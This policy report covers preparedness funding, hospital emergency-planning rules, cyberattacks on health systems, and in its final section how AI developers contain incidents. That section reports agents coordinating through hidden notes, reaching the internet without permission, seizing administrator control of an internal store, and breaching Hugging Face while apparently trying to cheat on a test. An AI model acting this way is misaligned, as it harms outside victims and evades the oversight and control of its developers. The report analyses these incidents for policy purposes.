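The president's 2027 request would widen the gap between medicines and hospitals. It would cut BARDA by 28 per cent and Project BioShield by 15 per cent, leave the stockpile's budget unchanged, and end the hospital grants. It would also end the $6 million programme that supports Medical Reserve Corps volunteers. ASPR says it would end the hospital grants because they have helped states for more than 20 years and states can now pay for the work themselves.

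Governors are as tempted as presidents to cut preparedness spending in a quiet year, even though states may know their own hospitals best. Most states also have to balance their budgets, so a recession could reduce preparedness in many of them at once.

The administration also proposed ending the grants in 2026, but Congress kept them. This time the House Appropriations Committee has accepted most of the cut. On 9 June it voted 34 to 28 for a bill that leaves $70 million for hospital preparedness, according to EIN Presswire's *Appropriations bill for FY 2027 advanced by House committee*. The $237 million cut is almost as large as the grants. The committee says the bill would add $105 million for developing and buying medical countermeasures. Project BioShield and the stockpile would gain funding, and ASPR as a whole would lose only $44 million, according to Rock-Torcivia (2026) in *House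 puts $48.8 billion toward biomedical research, cuts CDC by $1 billion*.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own health bill on 16 November, more than six weeks into the 2027 fiscal year. The two chambers still have to agree, so the hospital grants may survive again. If the grants are lost, the federal government will have protected funding for its medicines better than funding for the hospitals that would use them. A hospital with no trained staff to spare would benefit less from a delivery of drugs during an outbreak.

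### How much money would be enough?

Steady funding can also be too small. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) estimates that the government's work on medical countermeasures will cost $66.9 billion from 2025 to 2029. If funding stayed at the level the president requested for 2026, it would fall short by $33.5 billion, or half the total. ASPR says that regular funding has "never been sufficient" to meet all the requirements.

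This estimate is closer to a wish list than a budget, because it deliberately ignores competing uses of the money. BARDA's share, which includes Project BioShield and influenza, would rise from $1.8 billion in 2026 to $13.7 billion in 2027, more than any agency could easily spend well in a year. Congress also approved more for 2026 than the president requested, and maintaining those levels would shrink the gap by about $2 billion. Even so, the slow erosion of funding since 2023 is far too small to explain the shortfall.

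### What lapsed with the preparedness law

Funding continued after PAHPA's core authorities expired in 2023. Project BioShield, the stockpile and BARDA have legal authority with no end date, and all three received more dollars in 2026 than in 2023. Congress also kept funding the hospital grants.

A lapse matters more for powers that Congress grants for a limited time. ASPR has asked for permanent authority to hire staff for its disaster medical teams without the usual federal hiring process, and to extend the end dates of three expert advisory committees. If a hiring power expires in a quiet year, the loss may not cause problems until officials need doctors within days.

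Renewing the law also gives Congress a regular occasion to change how the programmes work. The 2013 renewal, for example, gave the head of ASPR responsibility for coordinating the stockpile. Without a renewal, Congress can still make such changes in other laws, but nothing prompts it to look at the whole system.

Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, and Neal Dunn, a Republican from Florida, introduced a bill to renew PAHPA on 24 November 2026. Trahan's office says it would support hospitals and health departments, strengthen the stockpile, improve coordination between federal agencies and increase oversight by Congress. At the end of November the bill was still at the first stage. Like the bills on DNA orders, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then. Even if it becomes law, Congress will still have to approve most of the money each year.

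### Losing the people and the projects

A government's budget can hold steady while it loses the staff who would use the money. Up to 30 experts at the White House worked on biological threats under President Biden. Under President Trump, at times nobody has worked on them full time, according to a Washington Post investigation that The Daily Beast summarises. Those who filled in included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-time researcher and an Air Force doctor who otherwise advised the White House medical office. The administration also closed a health security unit at the National Security Agency and broke up teams at the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

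A White House spokesperson replied that the administration's commitment to addressing AI and biological risks was "clear and ongoing" and pointed to its 2025 AI Action Plan. OpenAI has recently briefed the White House and half a dozen agencies on biological risks. A larger team doesn't necessarily write better plans, but the White House team's main job was to coordinate agencies with overlapping responsibilities. Temporary staff are badly placed to do that in an emergency because they may not know whom to call. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) urges Trump to restore that capacity before the next crisis.

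Congress had tried to make some of this work permanent. A law passed at the end of 2022 created the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which opened in 2023. By law, its director and the head of ASPR jointly chair the committee that coordinates medical countermeasures. Van Beusekom reports that officials idled the office in June 2025. Legislation alone may therefore not sustain preparedness through quiet years.

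The government can also cancel projects without reducing the budget that funds them. In August 2025 the health department announced that BARDA would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. An mRNA vaccine gives the body's cells instructions for making part of a virus, so scientists can quickly adapt it to a new virus. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said these vaccines did not protect well against upper-airway infections such as COVID-19 and influenza. He wanted to spend the money on broader vaccines that keep working as viruses mutate.

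The mRNA vaccines prevented severe COVID-19 much better than they prevented infection, and preventing severe illness would matter more after an attack with a lethal virus. Broader vaccines would be valuable if they worked, but the government gave up a proven method before it had a replacement. Meanwhile, BARDA's budget rose by $35 million between 2025 and 2026, so anyone looking only at the totals would have missed the change.

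### Cyber defence and a European comparison

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, shrank from about 3,400 employees to about 2,400 during 2025, although its field has had no quiet years. The administration also asked Congress to cut the agency's 2026 budget by nearly $500 million, or about a sixth, saying that CISA had strayed into policing misinformation and should return to protecting networks.

The cuts came from a political dispute about what the agency should do. They can't be explained by people forgetting a rare danger, because criminals were attacking hospitals throughout that year. Protected funding works well against forgetfulness but less well against a government that objects to an agency's work, since officials can leave posts empty even when the money is available. In the health department, ASPR's small cybersecurity budget stayed the same from 2025 to 2026, and the president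 has requested the same amount for 2027.

The European Union's health programme follows the expected pattern of cuts after a crisis more closely, but it kept most of its increase. The programme received €449 million for the seven years before the pandemic and about €5.3 billion for 2021 to 2027. In February 2024, governments agreed to cut €1 billion to help fund Ukraine and other priorities, which still left almost ten times the earlier budget. The programme covers more than emergencies, so these figures are only a rough guide to spending on preparedness.

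### Ways to protect the money

Funding a project for several years at once gives a legislature fewer chances to cut the money. Suppose a vaccine takes eight years to develop and each budget vote carries a 10 per cent chance of ending the project. The project has a 43 per cent chance of surviving eight annual votes, but an 81 per cent chance if the legislature votes every four years, because it then faces only two votes. That difference would matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to start.

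The United States tried advance funding with Project BioShield. Congress created the project in 2004 and set aside about $5.6 billion for the ten years to 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield* (2011). This did not fully protect the money, because Congress later moved some of it to other purposes. Since the ten years ended, Congress has funded the project one year at a time. The Congressional Research Service (2014) listed the choice between annual and advance funding as an issue for Congress.

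Advance funding also commits the government before anyone knows which projects will succeed, so an agency with ten years of money has less reason to abandon a failing drug. Contracts that release each payment only when a company reaches an agreed stage would help, provided the agency can spend the unspent money on another project.

A weaker protection is to give an agency unlimited time to spend money Congress has already approved. ASPR receives $280 million of its $308 million influenza budget with no spending deadline. This suits influenza because officials cannot predict which strain will threaten people next, and a deadline might push them to buy the wrong vaccine. But it doesn't secure the next year's money, and the influenza budget fell by $20 million between 2024 and 2025.

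A dedicated fund goes further by giving preparedness its own source of income, such as a small fee on DNA orders or on the sales of large AI companies. The money would arrive whether or not voters were worried. But if the fund raised $300 million a year, Congress could cut the regular preparedness budget by the same amount, leaving total spending unchanged. A law could guard against this by requiring regular spending to stay above a set level before the fund pays out.

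Preparedness relies less on politicians' promises when the government buys products that people also need every day. Since 2024, Project BioShield has supported several products with ordinary uses, including two antibiotics for resistant infections and a treatment for severe burns in children. Hospitals that buy them help keep the factories open. If a factory sells 80 per cent of its output to hospitals and the rest to the government, and Congress halves the government's purchases, the factory loses a tenth of its sales, rather than the half it would lose if the government were its only customer.

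Everyday demand does not support every supplier. Almost nobody needs a smallpox drug in an ordinary year, and American hospitals may prefer cheaper imported gloves to ones from factories the government helped build during the pandemic. The House's 2027 bill would ban the stockpile from buying Chinese supplies, which would give American manufacturers some steady business but cost taxpayers more.

The best way to protect funding through quiet years depends on what the money buys. Advance funding suits a drug with no ordinary market, because its maker needs to know that the government will still be buying years later. Products with everyday uses need less protection. Staff are the hardest to keep funded, because they need salaries every year. Paying hospitals to employ people who treat patients in ordinary weeks and train for emergencies a few days a year would probably last longer than paying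 for a separate team.

### What record would settle the question

A good record would show each programme's funding for every year from 2001, adjusted for inflation, with emergency money listed separately. Comparing a few selected years can't settle the question, because 2002 was a peak for the state grants and almost any later year looks poor beside it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* asks agencies for part of this record. Each budget request would have to state when a programme's authorisation last applied, and how much money the programme received then and receives now.

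Researchers would also need to compare preparedness funding with funding for other domestic programmes of a similar size. If hospital preparedness grants fell by 60 per cent while comparable programmes fell by 10 per cent, something about preparedness probably made it easier to cut. If the comparable programmes also fell by 60 per cent, the cause would be general spending cuts, and a special fund for preparedness would be harder to justify.

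The record should include what the money maintained, such as the number of filled posts, trained hospital staff and production lines that could start within a month. Those figures would have shown that the White House office was empty and the vaccines had been cancelled, which the budget totals did not show.

More time would also help, because the state grants took 14 years to lose half their value and only six years have passed since COVID-19 began. If there is no other pandemic by 2035, the claim that preparedness money always shrinks over time will look wrong for the stockpile and BARDA if their budgets are about the same as now after inflation, and right if they have fallen by 40 per cent.

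ASPR could make that judgement easier by publishing its five-year estimate of needs on time. The law requires an update every March, but the July 2026 edition was the first since March 2024, and ASPR has asked Congress to let it report every two years.

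## Do legal duties make hospitals and essential services readier?

Congress can require hospitals to prepare even in years when it gives them little money to do so. The main American requirement of this kind is that hospitals maintain an emergency preparedness programme to receive Medicare payments. Supporters expect such a rule to keep hospitals ready even when nobody is worried about an emergency, while critics expect it to produce paperwork that nobody uses in one.

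### The Medicare rule

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which makes those payments, decided in 2013 that the existing "regulatory patchwork" fell far short of what was needed. The Congressional Research Service's *Implementation Date Nears for HHS Emergency Preparedness (EP) Rule* quotes that judgement and says its new rule applies to 17 kinds of health care provider. CMS published the final version, *Emergency Preparedness Requirements for Medicare and Medicaid Participating Providers and Suppliers*, in September 2016 and gave providers until November 2017 to comply.

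The Code of Federal Regulations' *Condition of participation* (2018) requires a hospital to assess the hazards it faces and write a plan that names the services it will keep running and the people who take charge if the usual managers are absent. The hospital must have policies for feeding patients and staff, running on emergency power, evacuating the building and keeping medical records available. It also needs a second way to communicate and a training programme for its staff.

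Hospitals must test the plan twice a year. One test is a full-scale exercise, with other local organisations if possible, and the other can be a tabletop exercise. A hospital that has used its plan in a real emergency may skip the next full-scale exercise. After each test or emergency, the hospital must analyse how it did and revise the plan if necessary.

State officials or private accreditation bodies inspect hospitals, typically about every three years. They read the plan, look for training records and exercise reports, and ask staff what they would do. They do not normally watch an exercise, so they can confirm that a hospital held its two exercises without finding out whether the night staff could treat patients if the computers stopped working.

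If a hospital fails the inspection, it has to submit a plan to correct the problem. CMS cannot fine hospitals for breaking these conditions, so its only real sanction is to end their Medicare payments. That would close many hospitals, so officials are reluctant to do it over minor failings such as an out-of-date telephone list.

The rule was cheap by the standards of hospital regulation. K&L Gates (2016), a law firm, reported an official estimate that it would cost $373 million in the first year and $25 million a year afterwards, spread across more than 72,000 providers. That averages about $5,200 per provider in the first year and $350 in each later year. Hospitals will have spent more than small clinics, but sums like these pay for planning and training, not for equipment or spare staff.

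### What the rule leaves out

A hospital must plan to have food, water and medicines in an emergency, but the rule does not set how many days they must last, so a one-day plan and a two-week plan can both comply. The rule also does not require spare beds or reserve nurses.

CMS expects hospitals to consider cyberattacks, among other hazards, but its rule sets no minimum time that a hospital must be able to work without its computers. A hospital that practises working on paper for four hours has met its duty to hold an exercise, although real outages have lasted weeks.

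CMS also dropped a proposal to make hospitals test their generators for longer because it found no evidence that the extra testing would help, according to the American Hospital Association's *CMS releases final emergency preparedness rule* (2016). That was a sensible reason, but CMS also had little evidence about the effect of most of the other requirements.

CMS has since relaxed the rule. In 2019, *Regulatory Provisions to Promote Program Efficiency, Transparency, and Burden Reduction* let hospitals review their plans and retrain their staff every two years instead of every year. Hospitals no longer had to document their attempts to contact local emergency officials. They still had to run two exercises a year, while outpatient clinics had to run only one. That same year, CMS told inspectors to treat emerging infectious diseases as one of the hazards a hospital should plan for.

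### What inspectors and auditors found

The rule led some hospitals to review their plans. *Emergency Preparedness CoP Calls for Review, Upgrading Plans* (2017) reported that some had found their existing plans not quite sufficient, and that many would revise theirs before inspections began.

Hospital administrators also reported that their hospitals became readier in those years. In a 2018 report on emerging infectious diseases, the HHS inspector general found that 71 per cent of administrators thought their hospitals had been unprepared for Ebola in 2014, while 14 per cent said they were unprepared for such a disease in 2017. The Medicare rule probably explains little of that improvement, because it had barely come into force. Hospitals had also just been through the Ebola scare and received emergency money from Congress. These figures also rely on administrators' judgements of their own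 hospitals.

Compliance looks worse when auditors visit. Nursing homes have to follow a similar version of the rule, and when the inspector general's staff inspected about 150 of them in eight states, nearly all had safety or emergency planning failures. Many of the failures were minor, but they had persisted despite ordinary inspections.

The inspector general reported in 2021 that Medicare inspections had no consistent way of checking the computer security of hospitals' networked devices, such as scanners and infusion pumps. Accreditation bodies would examine the subject if a hospital had listed it as a hazard in its emergency plan, but hospitals seldom did, so a hospital that overlooked the risk could avoid being checked for it.

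In another audit, the inspector general concluded that CMS's checks on preparedness for infectious disease were well designed, but that CMS could not make private accreditation bodies carry out special inspections when a new disease appeared. Most American hospitals choose private accreditation, so during the COVID-19 pandemic CMS had less power over them than someone reading the law might expect.

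None of these audits compared how patients fared in hospitals that complied and hospitals that did not. They show that the duty changed what hospitals wrote down and that enforcement was patchy, but not whether the duty changed what happened in an emergency.

### Four long outages

The WannaCry cyberattack of May 2017 disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England's National Health Service (NHS) and nearly 600 general practices. The National Audit Office estimated that the NHS cancelled about 19,000 appointments, and hospitals in five areas sent some emergency patients elsewhere. The health department had a national plan that set out who should do what, but had not tested it locally. At first nobody was sure who was in charge, and staff who had lost their email used their own phones to send messages. The attack could have been much worse if a security researcher had not found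 a way to stop the software from spreading on the first evening.

In May 2021, criminals encrypted about 80 per cent of the computer systems in Ireland's national health service. Hospitals cancelled outpatient appointments and scans, and some radiotherapy stopped. The consultancy PwC reviewed the attack and found that the service had almost no written plans for recovering from an incident on that scale. The government refused to pay a ransom, but the criminals handed over the decryption key after six days. Even with the key, technicians needed four months to restore nearly everything. Without it, they would have relied partly on backups that the service copied to offline tape only occasionally.

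The two large attacks of 2024 hit suppliers. One was Change Healthcare, an American company that passes bills between hospitals, pharmacies and insurers, which disconnected its systems in February. Its owner, UnitedHealth, paid a ransom of $22 million. Most pharmacies could process claims again within about two weeks, but the last services did not return until November. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals, 74 per cent reported an effect on patient care, such as delays in getting insurers to approve treatment, and 94 per cent a financial effect.

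In June, criminals attacked Synnovis, which runs laboratories for several London hospitals. Doctors could not get most blood tests at normal speed, and because matching blood for transfusions was difficult, the NHS appealed for donors whose blood suits almost any patient. The attack led to about 11,000 cancelled appointments and cost the public about £32.7 million, according to government figures in Mondaq's *The UK Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. One of the hospital trusts later confirmed that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's death.

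| Attack | Time to restore most or all services | Care lost | What people had planned or rehearsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, England, 2017 | About a week | About 19,000 appointments | A national plan that nobody had tested locally |
| Irish health service, 2021 | Four months | Outpatient appointments, scans and some radiotherapy | Almost no written plans for recovery on this scale |
| Change Healthcare, US, 2024 | Two weeks for most pharmacies, nine months for the last services | Delayed approvals and prescriptions | Backups existed, but the attack locked them too |
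| Synnovis, London, 2024 | Several months | About 11,000 appointments | Public accounts say little about rehearsals |

A hospital's own emergency plan would have helped most in the first two attacks. In the other two, hospital staff could not repair the failed system because it belonged to another company. They could have prepared only by arranging a second laboratory or another way to send bills, which may be too expensive for a small hospital.

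When Change Healthcare was attacked in 2024, it already had to follow the security rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the American health privacy law. The rule requires backups and a plan for working in an emergency. The attackers got in through a remote access portal that lacked multi-factor authentication, a second check on a user's identity besides a password. The rule requires reasonable safeguards but does not specifically mention multi-factor authentication. This general duty evidently did not prevent a basic mistake at one of the most important companies in American health care.

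### Deaths during ransomware attacks

The best-known attempt to measure how outages affect patients is *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), by Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay, health economists at the University of Minnesota. They matched a database of American ransomware attacks from 2016 to 2021 with Medicare payment records, then compared each attacked hospital week by week with hospitals that were not attacked over the same period.

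In the first week, attacked hospitals treated 17 to 25 per cent fewer Medicare patients than expected. Patient numbers returned to normal within about three weeks.

Deaths are harder to compare, because a hospital that turns ambulances away may admit a different mix of patients. The researchers therefore looked at patients who were already in the hospital when the attack began, since the attack could not have affected who was admitted. About three in 100 of these patients would normally have died in hospital, but during an attack about four in 100 did. They estimated that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients over the six years.

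That total leaves out younger patients and people who became ill during an attack and had to travel further. Attacks also strain neighbouring hospitals. During a San Diego hospital group's month-long outage in 2021, ambulance arrivals at two nearby emergency departments rose by 35 per cent (Dameff and colleagues, 2023). In Britain, however, Ghafur and colleagues (2019) found no increase in deaths at hospitals that WannaCry had infected. That attack was short, and a count of all deaths could easily miss a small increase.

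The American study makes a good case that long outages kill people, although it rests on a small number of deaths. It does not compare hospitals that had rehearsed with hospitals that had not, so it estimates the harm from outages but not how much preparation might reduce it. An attack on forty hospitals at once could be deadlier than forty separate attacks, because ambulances would have fewer places to go.

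### Nuclear plants and banks

American nuclear plants have a much stricter duty. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made emergency plans a condition of a plant's licence. Every two years, each plant's staff and the surrounding state and local authorities hold a large emergency exercise. NRC inspectors assess the staff, and Federal Emergency Management Agency evaluators assess the authorities. They watch people decide how serious the simulated accident is, warn the public and set up reception centres for evacuees.

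If officials find a serious weakness in the plans and nobody corrects it within four months, the NRC can order the reactor to shut down. Between the big exercises, it tracks how often staff make important decisions correctly in drills and real events. Inspectors give extra attention to any plant that falls below 90 per cent.

The threat to a plant's licence is credible. Shoreham, a completed nuclear plant on Long Island, closed in 1989 without operating commercially. People had argued for years over whether residents could evacuate in time, and the county had refused to take part in emergency planning. The case also shows a drawback of strong sanctions, since a local authority that opposed the plant could use the preparedness rules against it.

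The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires the most important financial firms to undergo a live attack test, normally at least every three years. National authorities choose which banks, insurers and other firms must be tested.

Specialists first study which criminals or states might attack the firm and how they work. Testers then use the same methods to attack the firm's live systems for at least 12 weeks. Only a small group inside the firm knows about the test, so the security staff respond as they would to a real attack. Afterwards, testers and defenders review the attack together, and the firm gives the authority a plan for fixing the weaknesses. The largest banks must hire outside testers every time. Other firms may use their own staff for some tests but must hire outsiders for at least every third one.

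| | American hospitals | American nuclear plants | Major EU financial firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required test | Two exercises a year, one of which can be a tabletop | Large exercise with local authorities every two years | Attack on live systems, normally at least every three years |
| Who judges the result | The hospital itself, while inspectors check its records | Federal inspectors and evaluators | Testers, mostly from outside, under a public authority |
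| Main sanction | Loss of Medicare payments | Shutdown of the reactor | Penalties under national law |
| Who pays | Mostly the hospital | Mostly the plant's operator | The firm |

Neither regime has been shown to work in a catastrophe. No American nuclear plant has had an accident like Fukushima since the exercises began, and participants know the date of each exercise in advance. The European tests are too new to have a record. Still, both regimes provide an outsider's judgement of how people performed, which the Medicare rule does not.

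### Money, evaluators and sanctions

A modest penalty that officials are willing to impose can change behaviour more than a ruinous one they are unwilling to impose. In an invented example, a hospital manager is deciding whether to spend $100,000 a year on serious rehearsals, and the hospital receives $100 million a year from Medicare. If CMS ends payments to only one in 10,000 hospitals that fail to prepare, the expected loss from not preparing is $10,000 a year, so skipping the rehearsals looks cheaper. If half of the unprepared hospitals had to pay a $500,000 fine instead, the expected loss would be $250,000, more than the rehearsals cost.

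Even a fine that regulators could use in practice would achieve little unless evaluators could tell which hospitals were unprepared. If inspectors see only documents, managers will concentrate on paperwork. The nuclear system avoids this by sending evaluators to watch emergency exercises, which is practical because the United States has only 54 plants and holds about 27 such exercises a year.

The country has roughly 6,000 hospitals. Running an exercise at each one every two years would mean 3,000 exercises a year. If each exercise took five evaluators three days, including travel and a report, the government would need about 225 full-time evaluators, each working 200 days a year. At $200,000 each, they would cost $45 million a year, less than a fifth of this year's hospital preparedness grants. The government could afford that in principle, but hospitals would also have to pay for the staff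 who took part.

Hospitals cannot raise money to meet legal duties the way banks and power companies can. A bank pays for its attack test out of its profits, and a plant operator pays out of electricity sales. Many small hospitals lose money in an ordinary year, so if the government requires them to buy new systems without helping to pay, they may close a clinic to comply.

These three conditions probably work best together, but nuclear plants have all of them, so their experience cannot show which one helps most. Reactors also differ from hospitals, which cannot let testers attack the live systems that run their ventilators. A hospital could instead run a similar test by turning off access to electronic records on one ward for a full day, with extra staff present to keep patients safe.

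### Security rules for American health data

In December 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed making the HIPAA security rule much more specific. The proposal would require multi-factor authentication, wider use of encryption, an equipment inventory, a network map and detailed plans for responding to an attack. Hospitals would also need written procedures for restoring their most important systems within 72 hours, a testable limit that the Medicare rule lacks.

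HHS estimated that the changes would cost about $9 billion in the first year, about 24 times the first-year cost of the Medicare preparedness rule. The department received nearly 5,000 comments. More than 100 health systems and other providers joined an association of hospital technology managers in asking it to withdraw the proposal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. They objected to the cost and the short time allowed.

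HHS has moved the expected date of the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) notes that HHS also reclassified it from a rule in its final stage to a "long-term action". Hospitals must still follow the existing rule, as Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027* points out, and HHS can still enforce it. HHS may yet drop or soften parts of the proposal, including the 72-hour target.

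### Reporting attacks to the American government

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require many organisations to report serious attacks to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA estimated in 2024 that about 316,000 organisations would have to comply, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). The draft rule lists hospitals among the groups it covers, according to Poireault's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026).

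The duty is not yet in force. CISA missed its September 2026 target and sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October. The review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027, about five years after Congress passed the law.

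These reports could help officials notice that many hospitals have the same problem and warn others. But if hospitals took the full 72 hours to report, the reports would come too late to help on the first morning. A hospital can also report an attack correctly and still have no way to look up its patients' allergies.

### The British cyber bill

British law has placed security duties on NHS trusts since 2018. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend these duties to data centres, companies that manage other organisations' computers, and suppliers that regulators designate as critical. Regulators could designate a laboratory company like Synnovis, which would close one of the gaps that the 2024 attacks exposed.

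Under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, organisations would have to send a first notice within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and a fuller report within 72. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) adds that technology providers would have to notify customers who had probably been harmed by an attack. The most serious breaches could bring a fine of £17 million, or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover if that is more. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) describe the penalties as the government first proposed them.

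A fine makes more sense for a private supplier than for an NHS trust, because the trust would pay it from money meant for patients. ADS's *Updating the UK’s cyber security regulations* says the bill would also let regulators recover all their costs from the organisations they supervise. That should make it easier to employ inspectors who can assess more than paperwork, although hospitals would have to pay the fees.

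The bill had almost finished passing through Parliament by the end of November 2026. The House of Commons considered changes from the House of Lords on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider it again on 7 December. Even after it becomes law, many of its measures will need further regulations.

A Lords committee called the bill's scope limited and asked ministers to give regulators enough money and staff to enforce it, according to Martin's *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (2026). A senior government cyber official told the committee that the public sector has "extremely low levels of resilience". Ministers said in October that they would look at strengthening the bill to protect hospitals and utilities from dangers linked to AI, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026).

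The Cabinet Office announced on 3 December that the government also plans to ban hospitals from paying ransoms (*Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, 2026). The government hopes criminals will lose interest in victims who cannot pay. *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (Zorz, 2026) reports doubts that attacks will fall. Medium and large organisations would have to report ransomware within 72 hours, but ministers have dropped an earlier plan to make every victim report (Martin, 2026, *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*).

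A ban on ransom payments makes preparation more important, because a hospital with poor backups can no longer pay for a decryption key as a last resort. Ireland's experience suggests that a key may not help much anyway, since technicians there had one within a week and still spent four months restoring systems. But if ministers introduce a ban before hospitals have good backups, patients could face longer outages.

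### The paperwork objection

Critics of legal duties say that regulators measure what is easy to measure. Sweden offers some recent support for this. Its Cybersecurity Act, which covers many public bodies and essential services, came into force in January 2026. Vinge's *The Swedish Cybersecurity Act Autumn 2026* (2026) found that in the first eight months of supervision, officials concentrated on whether organisations had registered and reported incidents. More detailed rules on security measures and audits applied only from October, so this early focus may not last.

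Required exercises can also become a formality. Brian Donohue, a security researcher, told IT Brew that many organisations hold tabletop exercises only because they have heard they should, and end up playing "infosec Dungeons and Dragons". An organisation that has to hold two a year has even less reason to ask what it wants to learn from them.

A legal duty to write emergency plans is worthwhile even if inspectors check nothing else, provided that officials do not mistake the plans for the ability to run a hospital on paper records for a month. During WannaCry, British staff lost time because nobody was sure who was in charge. After the 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service, technicians had to work out the order in which to restore systems while hospitals waited. A few accurate pages on these points would have helped in both countries, and they cost very little to write.

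Lawmakers can reduce the problem by specifying a result. For example, they could require a hospital to show that it can give medicines safely for three days without electronic records, and let it decide how. Such a rule would require less paperwork but more inspectors. It would also stay useful for longer than a list of security products, because AI is changing how attackers work.

### Small hospitals

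The same legal duty costs a small hospital more per patient than a large one. Suppose compliance takes one full-time specialist at $150,000 a year. A hospital that admits 30,000 patients a year would pay $5 per admission, while one that admits 1,000 would pay $150. The smaller hospital may also be unable to recruit a specialist.

Exempting small hospitals from legal duties would be the simplest answer, but it would leave out some of the patients who depend most on a working hospital. Some small hospitals are the only one for an hour in any direction. A patient turned away from a city hospital may reach another ten minutes later, but in a remote area the delay can be fatal.

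A better solution would be to keep the duty but let hospitals share the work of meeting it. Ten rural hospitals could jointly employ two specialists, share a provider of tested backups and send observers to each other's exercises. The federal programme of free cybersecurity help for rural hospitals could pay for some of this. If the government will not pay, it should at least give small hospitals longer to comply and require the cheapest measures first, such as multi-factor authentication and a printed list of contacts.

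Sharing a backup provider creates its own risk, because one failure at the provider can leave many hospitals without backups at the same time. Each hospital would need at least one copy that the provider's systems cannot reach.

### How to find out whether duties work

Comparing hospitals before and after the Medicare rule would prove little about its effect, because the COVID-19 pandemic and a rise in ransomware soon followed. Nearly every American hospital also had to comply at the same time, so there was no similar group to compare them with.

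Governments could learn more from the next rule by introducing it in stages. They could choose at random which hospitals start in the first year, and divide those into three groups. The first would have only the legal duty, the second would also have an outside evaluator, and the third would have both and receive money. Hospitals that start later would serve as the comparison. The results would show whether the duty alone improves readiness and what the evaluators and the money add.

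Measuring deaths would take too long. If rehearsals cut the death rate during an attack from 4 per cent to 3.5 per cent among patients already in hospital, researchers would need about 22,600 patients in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If 100 hospitals were attacked each year, with 100 such patients in each, the study would take at least four and a half years.

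Researchers could get an answer sooner by sending evaluators to both groups without warning to time simple tasks. The evaluators could measure how long nurses take to find a patient's allergies without a computer, and check whether the laboratory can deliver an urgent result on paper within an hour and whether technicians can restore one important system from a backup. When real attacks happen, researchers could also count the days each hospital spent without its records and the ambulances it turned away. If hospitals with the duty alone did no better than the comparison group, the critics would be right about paperwork. If only the hospitals that also had evaluators and money improved, legislators would know that a mandate without evaluators and money is not worth passing.

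## Do AI companies contain and report incidents without being compelled?

Lawmakers would have little reason to impose duties on AI developers if the developers already noticed incidents quickly, stopped them and told the people affected. In 2026, several developers had to respond when AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during the developers' own research and testing. The harm was small, and nobody intended an attack. The agents also ran on the developers' own computers and left records there, an advantage the developers would lack against a criminal. Each response can be judged by how long the company took to notice, how long the breach stayed open, when the victim learned of it and what the company changed afterwards.

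### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI had warnings roughly two months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving each other notes in an internal software store in May. By 26 May some had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a test of the models' hacking ability and advised that the test did not need to stop.

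The store failed on 4 July. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it, took it offline and rebuilt it. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders handling the failure did not know the agents had been using a message board or understand why that mattered. One team had seen the message board in May, but the information had not reached the people who decided whether to restart the tests.

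The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, apparently looking for ways to cheat on their test. Hugging Face itself detected them and cut off their access on 13 July, according to a timeline relayed by the blogger Dubach. It published an account on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and told the company. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

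The victim contained the breach in about two days, while OpenAI took eight days to notice it and nine to say anything. OpenAI took even longer to finish its own containment. It stopped the test on 20 July and had shut down most work involving that family of models by 23 July, but it found and stopped one more version on 29 July.

Other victims should prepare for a problem Hugging Face had when it tried to use leading commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says staff switched to an open-weight model on their own computers and finished in hours work that would usually take days. A hospital is unlikely to have such a model ready. AI companies could approve emergency responders in advance so that the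 filters do not block them during an attack.

### What the outside investigators could check

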